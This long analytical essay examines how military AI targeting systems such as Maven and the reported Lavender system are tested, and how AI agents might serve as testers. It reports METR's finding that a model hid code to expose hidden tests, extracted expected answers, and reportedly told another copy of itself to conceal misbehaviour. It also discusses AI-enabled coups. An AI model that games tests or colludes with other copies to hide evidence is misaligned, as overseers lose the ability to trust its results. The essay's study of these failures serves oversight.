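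In the corps's tests, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. The figures appear to come from a February 2024 Bloomberg feature. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, repeats them, and in August 2026 War on the Rocks still called them the most recent public test data. Neither article gives the number of images or makes clear whether "correct" means precision or recall.

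The number of images probably matters less. If Maven and the analysts had each judged only 50 separate objects, the 24-point gap would still be nearly three standard errors wide, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test was tiny. The corps's choice of images could matter a lot, because Maven's results have varied widely with the scene. UAS Vision reported on a first field trial in 2017, and *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, gives results from two countries.

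| Setting | Reported share correct |
|---|---|
| Middle East, first days of the 2017 trial | About 60% |
| Same trial, just over a week and several software updates later | About 80% |
| Afghanistan | 70% |
| Philippines | 30% |
| 18th Airborne Corps, published in 2024 | About 60% (analysts 84%) |

The 2017 models detected people, cars and buildings in drone video, so the rows do not show a trend. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* identifies these models as the project's first product. The project's developers updated the software during the trial, so they probably measured the 80% on scenes like those they had just corrected for. In the Philippines, people appeared against green jungle instead of the dusty ground the models had been trained on. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped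 in other terrain.

In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The review does not quantify the problem, but it reports that training one algorithm to fix it might take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

### Who did the testing

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes how the corps developed the system. Developers released new versions in 90-day cycles, which the corps timed to match a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon that served as the operational tests. Crews searched for practice targets, passed them up the chain of command and, in the later stages, fired live rounds at them. A contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing and evaluation alongside the exercises.

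This was a realistic way to test a model that changed every three months. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather shifted, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. But the corps was not independent of the system. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, its AI fires officer, was responsible for both developing Maven for artillery and putting it into use, and his commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The corps still produced an unflattering 60%, which suggests that its evaluators were not trying to make the system look good.

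Outside an exercise, operators would notice if a model stopped marking tanks in plain view, but they would be unlikely to notice if it began to miss camouflaged ones.

### What the accreditation pilot examines

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In 2024 it was overseeing the development of Maven's models, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Launches New AI Accreditation Pilot*. On 30 August 2024 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). GEOINT is intelligence from imagery and maps. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency wanted to set a new government standard for the robustness and reliability of computer-vision models. In Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024), Whitworth put the aim more simply, saying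 that anyone who touches the agency's code should understand "that we're staying principled".

NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests its models. The definition includes no minimum accuracy, so a programme could presumably earn accreditation with a model that is right 60% of the time, provided that it had measured this accuracy properly and told users about it.

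If accreditation covers the procedures, a retrained version that goes through them would presumably keep it, much as continuous authorization covers a software team's later releases. But a sound procedure can still use the wrong images, and a test set of mostly desert images would have missed the collapse in the Philippines. Accreditors would therefore have to review the test images as well as the documentation.

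In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg said that Maven would move from NGA to the CDAO within 30 days. The move may leave NGA's accreditors with no say over later versions.

### Why there is no newer figure

Nobody outside the programme can tell whether Maven now performs as well as the analysts. War on the Rocks blames the Pentagon's lack of independent benchmarking, and the cut to DOT&E has left fewer people to do it. Secrecy also makes outside assessment harder. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, so Manson had to rely on hundreds of interviews.

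Some secrecy about where a model fails is reasonable, as it is for the Navy's mine detectors, but an overall comparison of the model with analysts reveals much less. The corps's figures have been public since 2024, with no reported harm.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

Maven became much busier in 2026. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast of 27 March, discussed the war in Iran, then still under way, as the first full-scale AI war the United States had fought. The campaign began with roughly 1,000 Maven targets on the first day and reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon data cited by War on the Rocks. Project Maven claims to have since handled 5,000 targets in one day. Manson attributes the increase to the addition of large language models, before which the system could process about 1,000 targets a day (GZERO Media, 2026).

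The pace of targeting, measured as the length of a day divided by the number of targets, has changed since 2022, when the corps used Maven to send Ukraine the locations of Russian equipment.

| Reported output | Average interval |
|---|---|
| 267 locations on the busiest day of support to Ukraine | 5.4 minutes |
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 targets in a day | 17 seconds |

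These intervals do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked at once. Probasco gives enough detail to roughly estimate the time per person. Army leaders hoped that firing units could make 1,000 decisions an hour, and the corps's targeting cell had about 20 people. If such a cell made all of those decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get about 72 seconds of one person's attention.

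Strikes in Iran averaged about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 targets the software could nominate, so staff had room to reject most nominations. How many they rejected is not public. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify or cross-check was eroding, and Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

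The same report describes a revision of the American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revision anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, but warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. The report also mentions the Pentagon's investigation of a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. It does not attribute the strike to Maven. Still, a test like the corps's, of whether a model identified an object, would not guard against that kind of mistake, because a model can outline a building perfectly while everyone involved is wrong about who is inside.

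### The reported check on Lavender

No picture shows whether someone belongs to an armed group, so a system that tries to identify militants has to infer it. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), a joint investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers described such a system. They said it drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. It had learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives, such as whom they communicated with, and looked for the same characteristics in other people.

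Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes the probable method, positive unlabeled learning. Developers label some people as militants and leave everybody else unlabeled. The training data include no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot use them to count how many civilians the model wrongly flags. To estimate that number, somebody has to investigate a sample of the people it flags.

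Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that, about two weeks into the war that began on 7 October 2023, intelligence personnel checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged about 90% to be affiliated with Hamas. The Israeli army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists for junior militants. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. One senior officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. He described his role as "a stamp of approval". Others still assessed the expected harm to civilians before each strike, although sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

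The Israeli military denies most of this. Its statement, printed in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The military says it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one, and that analysts must independently verify each target under its directives and international law.

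Evidence cited by Human Rights Watch weakens one part of that denial. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The officer also stressed that people make the final decisions, which fits the military's account.

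It is harder to determine how carefully analysts reviewed each name. A directive can require an independent examination that officers skip under pressure, so both accounts could be partly true. The officers are anonymous, and their accounts differ on dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the war's first week or two, which is roughly when others said the approval came. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

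### What a 10% error rate means for 37,000 names

Suppose that the sample had 300 people and the checkers judged 30 of them to be wrongly marked. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.034

so the true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 6.6% and 13.4%. On a list of 37,000 names, an error rate of 10% means 3,700 people wrongly marked, and the range runs from about 2,400 to 5,000. This is not an estimate of deaths. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and an attack on a family home could kill many people who were never on it.

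The calculation assumes that the sample represented the whole list, which is doubtful. B. said that the number of names rose and fell with the threshold, and that on days without enough targets officers "attacked at a lower threshold". The model is less sure about the people a lower threshold adds, so lowering it will normally raise the error rate, by an amount that cannot be estimated from the original sample. As an invented example, suppose the officers checked a list of 20,000 names with 10% errors, then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, of which 30% were wrong. The full list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19%. Under a change plan like the one sketched earlier for a tank detector, a lower threshold would require a new check.

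One source said that in wartime Palestinians constantly change phones, lose them or hand them to relatives. Lavender's links between phones and people would have grown less reliable as the fighting displaced more of the population. If nobody repeated the check, the army was applying October's 90% figure to Gaza in November.

### What "correct" meant and who decided it

The checkers reportedly judged whether a person was affiliated with Hamas. The legal test in the military's own statement is narrower, requiring membership of an organised armed group or direct participation in hostilities. Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed its police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

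If the checkers used a similarly loose definition, they would have judged a police officer to be correctly marked. If, for example, 30 of the 270 people judged correct were ministry employees with no military role, the error rate in the sample would be 20% by the legal test instead of 10%. The same rate across the list would mean 7,400 people wrongly marked. Checking more samples would not have revealed the problem, because the checkers would have applied the same definition to them.

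The answers may also have come from the same surveillance as the ratings. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An analyst who checked the sample by reading messages from that phone could have made the same mistake as the software. Stronger evidence would have come from a source Lavender did not use, such as interviews with prisoners or captured membership records.

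Ynetnews, which summarises The Guardian's account of the check, attributes the 90% accuracy finding to the intelligence unit itself. The people who judged the answers therefore belonged to the organisation that wanted the targets, and according to B., commanders were shouting at officers for more targets at the time. The definition of "correct", the pass mark and the name of the person who approved the system are not public.

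Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so an army has to accept the machine's margin of error. The time needed for longer checks makes this less convincing. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes 206 hours. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working 12-hour days would finish in just over two weeks. Half an hour may be too little for a proper investigation, and the analysts had other work, but the army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name.

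B. made a better argument, that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grieving analysts make worse decisions. Testing this would require a comparison like the corps's, in which analysts and Lavender judge the same people and independent evidence establishes the correct answers. Lavender's 90% cannot be compared with the 84% for Maven's analysts, because recognizing a tank in a photograph is a very different problem from determining whether a man belongs to an armed group.

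### Careful sign-off and nominal sign-off

The corps's 84% comes from a test of analysts, so it is not evidence of how well a tired officer does with the machine's answer already on the screen. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose that Maven marks 100 objects, of which 60 are real targets, and that an analyst working independently correctly judges 84% of the real marks and 84% of the false ones.

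| Reviewer | Real targets accepted | False marks accepted | Accepted marks that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each mark independently | 50 | 6 | 89% |
| Leans on the machine, accepting 95% of real and half of false marks | 57 | 20 | 74% |
| Accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The careful reviewer rejects ten real targets, which a commander under attack might find unacceptable. The reviewer who accepts everything signs off without adding any information. All three appear in the records as human approval.

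Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Human Rights Watch summarises studies, including some on military uses, in which people scrutinised automated outputs less and kept relying on them despite contradictory information. The Red Cross has warned that the risk grows when people work fast or under pressure to produce many targets, and the officers described both conditions in Gaza. Language models may worsen the problem because, as War on the Rocks points out, they present their recommendations in articulate prose with precise coordinates.

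Soldiers do not always defer. Kraus recounts that the special operators who first received Maven in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They later used it even though its detections were wrong more than half the time, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. The corps's soldiers were also sceptical before they learned when to switch an algorithm off. These users could see the imagery and, at least sometimes, find out whether the software had been right. An officer with 20 seconds and a recorded voice could do neither. His check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man holding someone else's phone, which B. called the common error.

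Field accounts cannot measure automation bias, because nobody knows how many of the accepted marks were wrong. An army could measure it with a small test in which testers slip 20 marks they know to be false into a reviewer's normal queue, at the normal pace. A reviewer who catches 84% of false marks has less than one chance in a thousand of rejecting ten or fewer of the 20. Testers could also give a second group of reviewers the same images without the machine's marks, to see whether the marks change people's answers.

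Ordinary records would help commanders find mistaken approvals. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are all correct is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At that rate, an officer who approves 50 names without a rejection has almost certainly approved a mistake, and his commander could learn this from the log the same day.

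## AI systems as testers

An officer who approves fifty names in a row may be tired or under pressure, and a regression test finds only the failures that somebody thought of in advance. An AI agent, a language model that can run programs, read files and work through many steps on its own, might avoid both problems. An agent could propose new test cases for a retrained vehicle detector, label images, investigate failures and recommend whether to release the new version. Most of the public evidence on how well agents do these jobs concerns computer code, and much less concerns images.

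### New test cases from a written requirement

The Department of War's *AI-Augmented Testing*, a playbook for software teams, explains how to use a language model to propose tests. A person gives the model a written requirement and approves the tests it suggests. If a system must process requests within 3 seconds and log a warning after 5, the model might suggest one test below 3 seconds, one between 3 and 5, and one above 5.

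A detector might be required never to mark an ambulance as a target. An agent could suggest testing it on ambulances in snow, half hidden by a bridge or parked beside artillery. It could list hundreds of such slices in minutes, including some that no tester had thought of.

The playbook warns against "circular validation", in which the model writes tests from the existing code, and the tests then confirm whatever the code already does. It cites research in which tests generated from poor code were 47% worse at finding bugs. The same mistake is easy to make with a detector. If an agent takes the old version's output as correct, and the old version had marked a tractor as a tank, a new version that correctly ignores the tractor will fail the agent's test and appear to have regressed.

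Someone still has to obtain the images. The playbook advises against using generative models to produce sensor data whose exact format matters or images that could resemble real mission objects. CSIAC also cautions that synthetic data raises additional concerns in testing AI. For example, tyre wear on a simulated tank reflects what the simulator's designers imagined. An agent's ideas are therefore most useful as a list of photographs for people to take.

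According to the playbook, generative AI can improve test accuracy by up to 57%, code coverage by 12% and bug detection by 24% compared with manual testing. Those figures are for ordinary software, and the playbook explicitly excludes the testing of AI models. It also excludes "autonomous test acceptance", so a model may suggest tests and summarise results, but only people decide what is correct. Instruction 8430.01 likewise requires scrutiny of AI-written tests.

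For images, researchers have demonstrated one part of the job, flagging suspicious labels for people to confirm, as in the study of label errors described earlier. Vendors claim more for tools such as those from Arize AI and Fiddler AI in the Navy's mine-hunting project, but they have not published how many failures the tools found or missed. Neither company's tool is an agent that tests a retrained detector from start to finish.

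### Audits of two coding benchmarks

Two 2026 audits by OpenAI show how automated tests can fail and how well agents can check them. The audits examined SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which measure how well a model repairs software. The model receives a description of a fault in a real open-source program and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that the rest of the program still works.

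OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and keeping 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

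At least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems, or about 82, had flawed tests or descriptions. That is one in six of the whole benchmark, and the other 362 problems were not audited. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description. For example, one test required a specific function name, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described, as in one problem whose tests covered three faults when its description covered only one.

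A separate check found that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix for each problem and up to 15 turns to get details of it from three other models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google. A judge model rated how much they revealed, and people reviewed the worst cases. All the models could reproduce a fix or specific wording for some problems. This is a good example of an AI tester because GPT-5 tried far more conversations than people would have, and people could confirm what it found.

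OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement on their reports. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task.

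| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main flaw was tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The agents did well overall, and the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. But the agents reported fewer than half as many tasks as the engineers did in which the tests checked too little. This is the most dangerous kind of flaw for a release decision because it lets a bad fix pass. The comparison also favours the agents more than it appears to, since the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

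### Why it took an audit

The result of a flawed test looks like any other pass or fail. When a correct fix failed a test because of a function's name, it received the same failing score as a bad fix. Somebody had to read the problem, the test and the fix together to tell the two apart.

Scores that are too high attract even less attention. On SWE-bench Pro, leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which looked like progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Neither audit looked at every problem. The first started from failures, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy. In the second, nobody rechecked the 445 tasks that the filter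 had not flagged, and a test that accepts every solution produces few failures for a filter to detect.

Each of these flaws has a counterpart in a test set of target images:

| Flaw in the coding benchmarks | Counterpart for a vehicle detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on an unstated detail | The box must fit the vehicle more tightly than any crew needs | A good version fails |
| Tests check for something the task did not ask for | Labels give the exact tank model in images too blurred to show it | A good version fails |
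| Tests check too little | Every tank in the set is bare | A bad version passes |
| The model has seen the answers | Test images come from the same video as training images | A bad version passes |

Images are harder to audit than code. An engineer who doubts a test can run the program to check it, but analysts and AI agents alike may never be able to tell from an image what a shape under a camouflage net was. The correct label has to come from a record made when the image was taken, such as the position of a vehicle on a test range.

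Labelling mistakes also persist. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors from older benchmarks reappeared in newer ones after people had begun to treat the original labels as settled. Regression tests are prone to this problem because testers keep the cases for years. If a tractor were labelled "tank", every later version that identified it correctly would fail that case, and developers who retrained the model until it passed would teach it to attack tractors.

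### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

Even with correct tests, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task it hid code in an early submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

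| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The three estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although the model's behaviour was the same in each. METR published all three and called none robust. METR judged the model's capability from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend.

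Testers of a detector face a similar choice. Shaya's radar networks often named the right vehicle when they could see only the ground around it. Those answers are correct on a test range but would be worthless in a new place. Testers can count them as successes, which gives a high score, or as failures, which requires a further test with the vehicles blanked out. They should decide before seeing the results, because afterwards the developer will usually prefer the interpretation that lets the update pass.

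GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour also matters because agents like it might do the testing. An agent that retrains a detector and can reach the test harness could fit the detector to the held-out images, much as GPT-5.6 Sol looked for hidden tests. METR also mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A developer who used one copy to build an update and another to approve it would run the same risk. At a minimum, the agent that builds the update should have no access to the independent test dataset and no way to message the agent that tests it.

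### When builder and tester make the same mistakes

Using separate agents to build and test a model does not make their errors independent. If both agents tend to be wrong about the same images, the tester's approval is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picking among the three wrong options would give a third. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picking. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it usually scored less accurate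 models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, which had known answers, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

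The effect on labelling is easy to calculate. Suppose two AI models each label 1,000 new images as "tank" or "not a tank", and each is wrong on 10% of them. The developer keeps the images on which they agree. With an error rate p and a correlation r between the errors, the share that both get wrong is

both wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With only two possible labels, two wrong answers always agree.

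| Correlation between errors | Images on which they agree | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 820 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 0.07 | 833 | 16 (2.0%) |
| 0.42 | 896 | 48 (5.3%) |
| 1 (identical) | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

When two models share errors, they agree more often, and the labels they agree on are less accurate. A detector trained on these labels and tested on other labels from the same two models would score higher for repeating their mistakes.

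The two middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which language models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's own models. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. However, the open-weight models were less accurate, so a second model with more independent errors may also make more of them.

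Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The effective-sample-size formula used earlier for video frames turns nine such judges into

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements about language. People share errors too, though less. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective votes on this task, and 4.0 to 4.8 on two others.

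### Later evidence for and against

Other studies found an effect in the same direction but of different sizes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models in forecasting events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured 0.43 across six laboratories' models on 41 questions, but treats that number as unreliable because it changed with the scoring.

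Some of the apparent similarity may come from the test format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for signs that 24 models lacked the same knowledge. The largest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one small model. Without that model, only a marginal pattern remained. Shared letter preferences could inflate agreement on multiple-choice questions, but they can hardly explain the forecasting result.

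There is also evidence that using different models helps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that the correlation between errors was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 for different models of one family and 0.47 across families. Panels with less correlated errors gained more from voting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how different 38 models were from the space saved by compressing their answers together. The most different pairs had about half the excess shared errors of the most similar pairs. A force could use a measure like this to choose a tester before it had any labelled data.

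Using a tester model from a different company does not ensure that its errors are independent of the target model's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checking model from another family did not reduce shared errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and test software, cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. It recommends measuring the correlation between builder and tester, and repeating the measurement whenever either model is updated.

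All these studies used language models, so their percentages do not transfer to detectors, but the mechanism applies, as in the earlier example of the trucks with heaters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that tricks that work on many models at once can fool any AI checker. If a camouflage pattern makes the detector miss a vehicle, an AI system that labels the test images may label that vehicle as a bush, and the test would record no miss.

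### Where AI testers are most useful

AI testers could examine far more than people do. Freeman, Robert and Wojton, specialists in software and defence testing, expect AI tools to make testing faster, more efficient and more accurate, from designing test cases to running tests continuously. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 20,000 new images from a week of drone flights would need about 56 hours. An agent could go through them overnight and apply the same standard to every image. It could also compare the old and new versions of the model on each image, group the disagreements by terrain and sensor, and write up each group for the developers. It could do this for every vendor in the harness that the Pentagon sought under Mystic Depot.

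An AI tester's consistency is partly a drawback. A tired analyst makes scattered mistakes that a colleague may catch, but an agent that mistakes one type of decoy for a launcher will do so every time. The consistency also lasts only until the agent's maker replaces its underlying model, and then the agent itself needs a regression test.

The strongest case for AI testers is in searching for failures. If an agent reports that the new version misses trucks beside haystacks, it can show the images, and a person can check ten of them in a few minutes. A false report wastes only those minutes. If the agent reports no faults, a person has nothing to check and must rely on the agent's ability to find them. Having agents search and people confirm therefore gains most of the coverage at little risk, while the risk of letting agents approve updates depends on how often they miss faults.

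Testers can measure that by giving an agent versions of the detector with known faults. They might retrain it on frames with the trucks unlabelled, or on data that leaves out a season. These versions take computing time but little labour. As with ten correct labels, catching ten faulty versions out of ten would prove little. The agent would need to catch 59 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 5% of such faults. The faults must also resemble real ones, and people would again have to choose them.

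A person can recheck the labels on a random sample of the images where the AI models agree. In the invented example, rechecking 300 agreed labels would turn up about 4 errors if the models' errors were independent and about 16 if they had a correlation of 0.42. The person could distinguish the two cases in two or three hours, provided they had better evidence of the correct labels than the images the models saw.

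## Human testers as a check on those who command the weapons

An AI agent that tests a detector works for whoever runs it. Human testers also work for someone, but they can refuse to approve a version, hold it back while they ask questions, or report what they have seen. One reason to keep people involved in approving retrained models is to catch errors. Another is to limit power, because it is harder for one person to turn a weapon to an unlawful purpose if many others must approve it first.

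### Why force has needed other people's cooperation

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. They point out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, which spreads power through a society. Machines that replaced those people and obeyed one leader would remove this limit on a leader's power. They worry most about the military, where competition could rush autonomous weapons into service and a head of state could press for systems that put his commands first, despite nominal legal constraints.

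The argument that people can check unlawful orders by refusing them mainly concerns soldiers and officials, but it extends to testers, who see a new version before any unit does. If each person who handles an unlawful request independently has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that at least one of 30 people objects is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. With three people it is 27%. Thirty people whom the same commander picked, or who all fear him, may provide only as much protection as a few independent people. AI judges that share errors have a similar problem.

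The argument is limited here because Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, which a vehicle detector does not. A semi-autonomous drone also needs a crew, who can refuse to launch it. But as weapons need fewer people to operate them, more of the remaining human judgement is exercised in deciding whether to approve them. The revised American targeting doctrine states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

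A tester can also refuse more easily than a soldier. In *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, a reply to two other writers, Parsons (2025) argues that the military's duty to obey civilian orders is not absolute, and that political neutrality calls for disobedience in some extraordinary circumstances. An officer would find that standard hard to apply under pressure. A tester can report that a version is not ready without having to justify disobedience, because such reports are part of the job.

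### What testers can learn about purpose

Testers measure how well a targeting model performs and seldom learn what it will be used for. A test shows how often a detector finds trucks, and the result is the same whether the trucks belong to an invading army or to farmers on their way to a protest. The commander chooses the mission later and can change it without retraining the model.

Some updates reveal more than others about how a weapon will be used. If developers receive an order to add police cars or crowds as target classes, the people who collect and label the images will know, and so will testers who have to photograph streets in their own country. The Pentagon's manual requires the independent test dataset to represent the operations that the system will be used in, which gives testers a good reason to ask where and against whom. Testers would learn nothing about the intended targets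 from an update that only adds pictures of a familiar truck.

A test excludes unlawful targets only if somebody writes that condition into it. The hypothetical pass rule for a vehicle detector limits how often the detector can mark ambulances as targets. Without that limit, a version that marked every ambulance would pass if it found enough military vehicles. With the limit in place, software has an advantage over a human tester because a superior cannot frighten it into overlooking a failure, but that advantage lasts only as long as nobody edits the rule.

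People also have to write the standard that the condition enforces. The revised doctrine recognises that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but NDTV reports that it does not supply them. Testers could set their own limits, but a commander could fairly ask who had authorised those limits.

Early testing matters more when software proposes targets. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that such systems structure the options before a person gets involved, and that people under time pressure struggle to verify the recommendations independently. If an officer has 20 seconds to review a name, the testers may have been the last people with time to check the software.

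### Testers without a veto

Testers' objections can delay a bad version or make its release embarrassing, but an official decides whether to field it. A defence secretary can shrink the test office, as Hegseth did, and a board can waive requirements that are not set by law.

Leaders can also change who the testers are. In a reply to a summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested, without endorsing the view, that cynical leaders might respond to the risk of such coups by installing their own allies to supervise AI laboratories. The same concern applies to test offices, because a loyal appointee has the same authority to approve a system as an independent one.

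Reorganisation can have a similar effect unintentionally. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials will ask Congress to give the command acquisition powers and other powers like those of a military service. If Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Owen West, who leads the project, is on leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which set up the Navy's mine-detection pipeline.

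A single command could improve testing by pooling images from every service and ending duplicate work. It could also put the people who buy the drones, fly them and hold the images under one commander. Vincent's milestones cover careers, legal powers and the choice of commander, but not testing. Each service has its own operational test agency, so someone will have to decide who tests for the new command.

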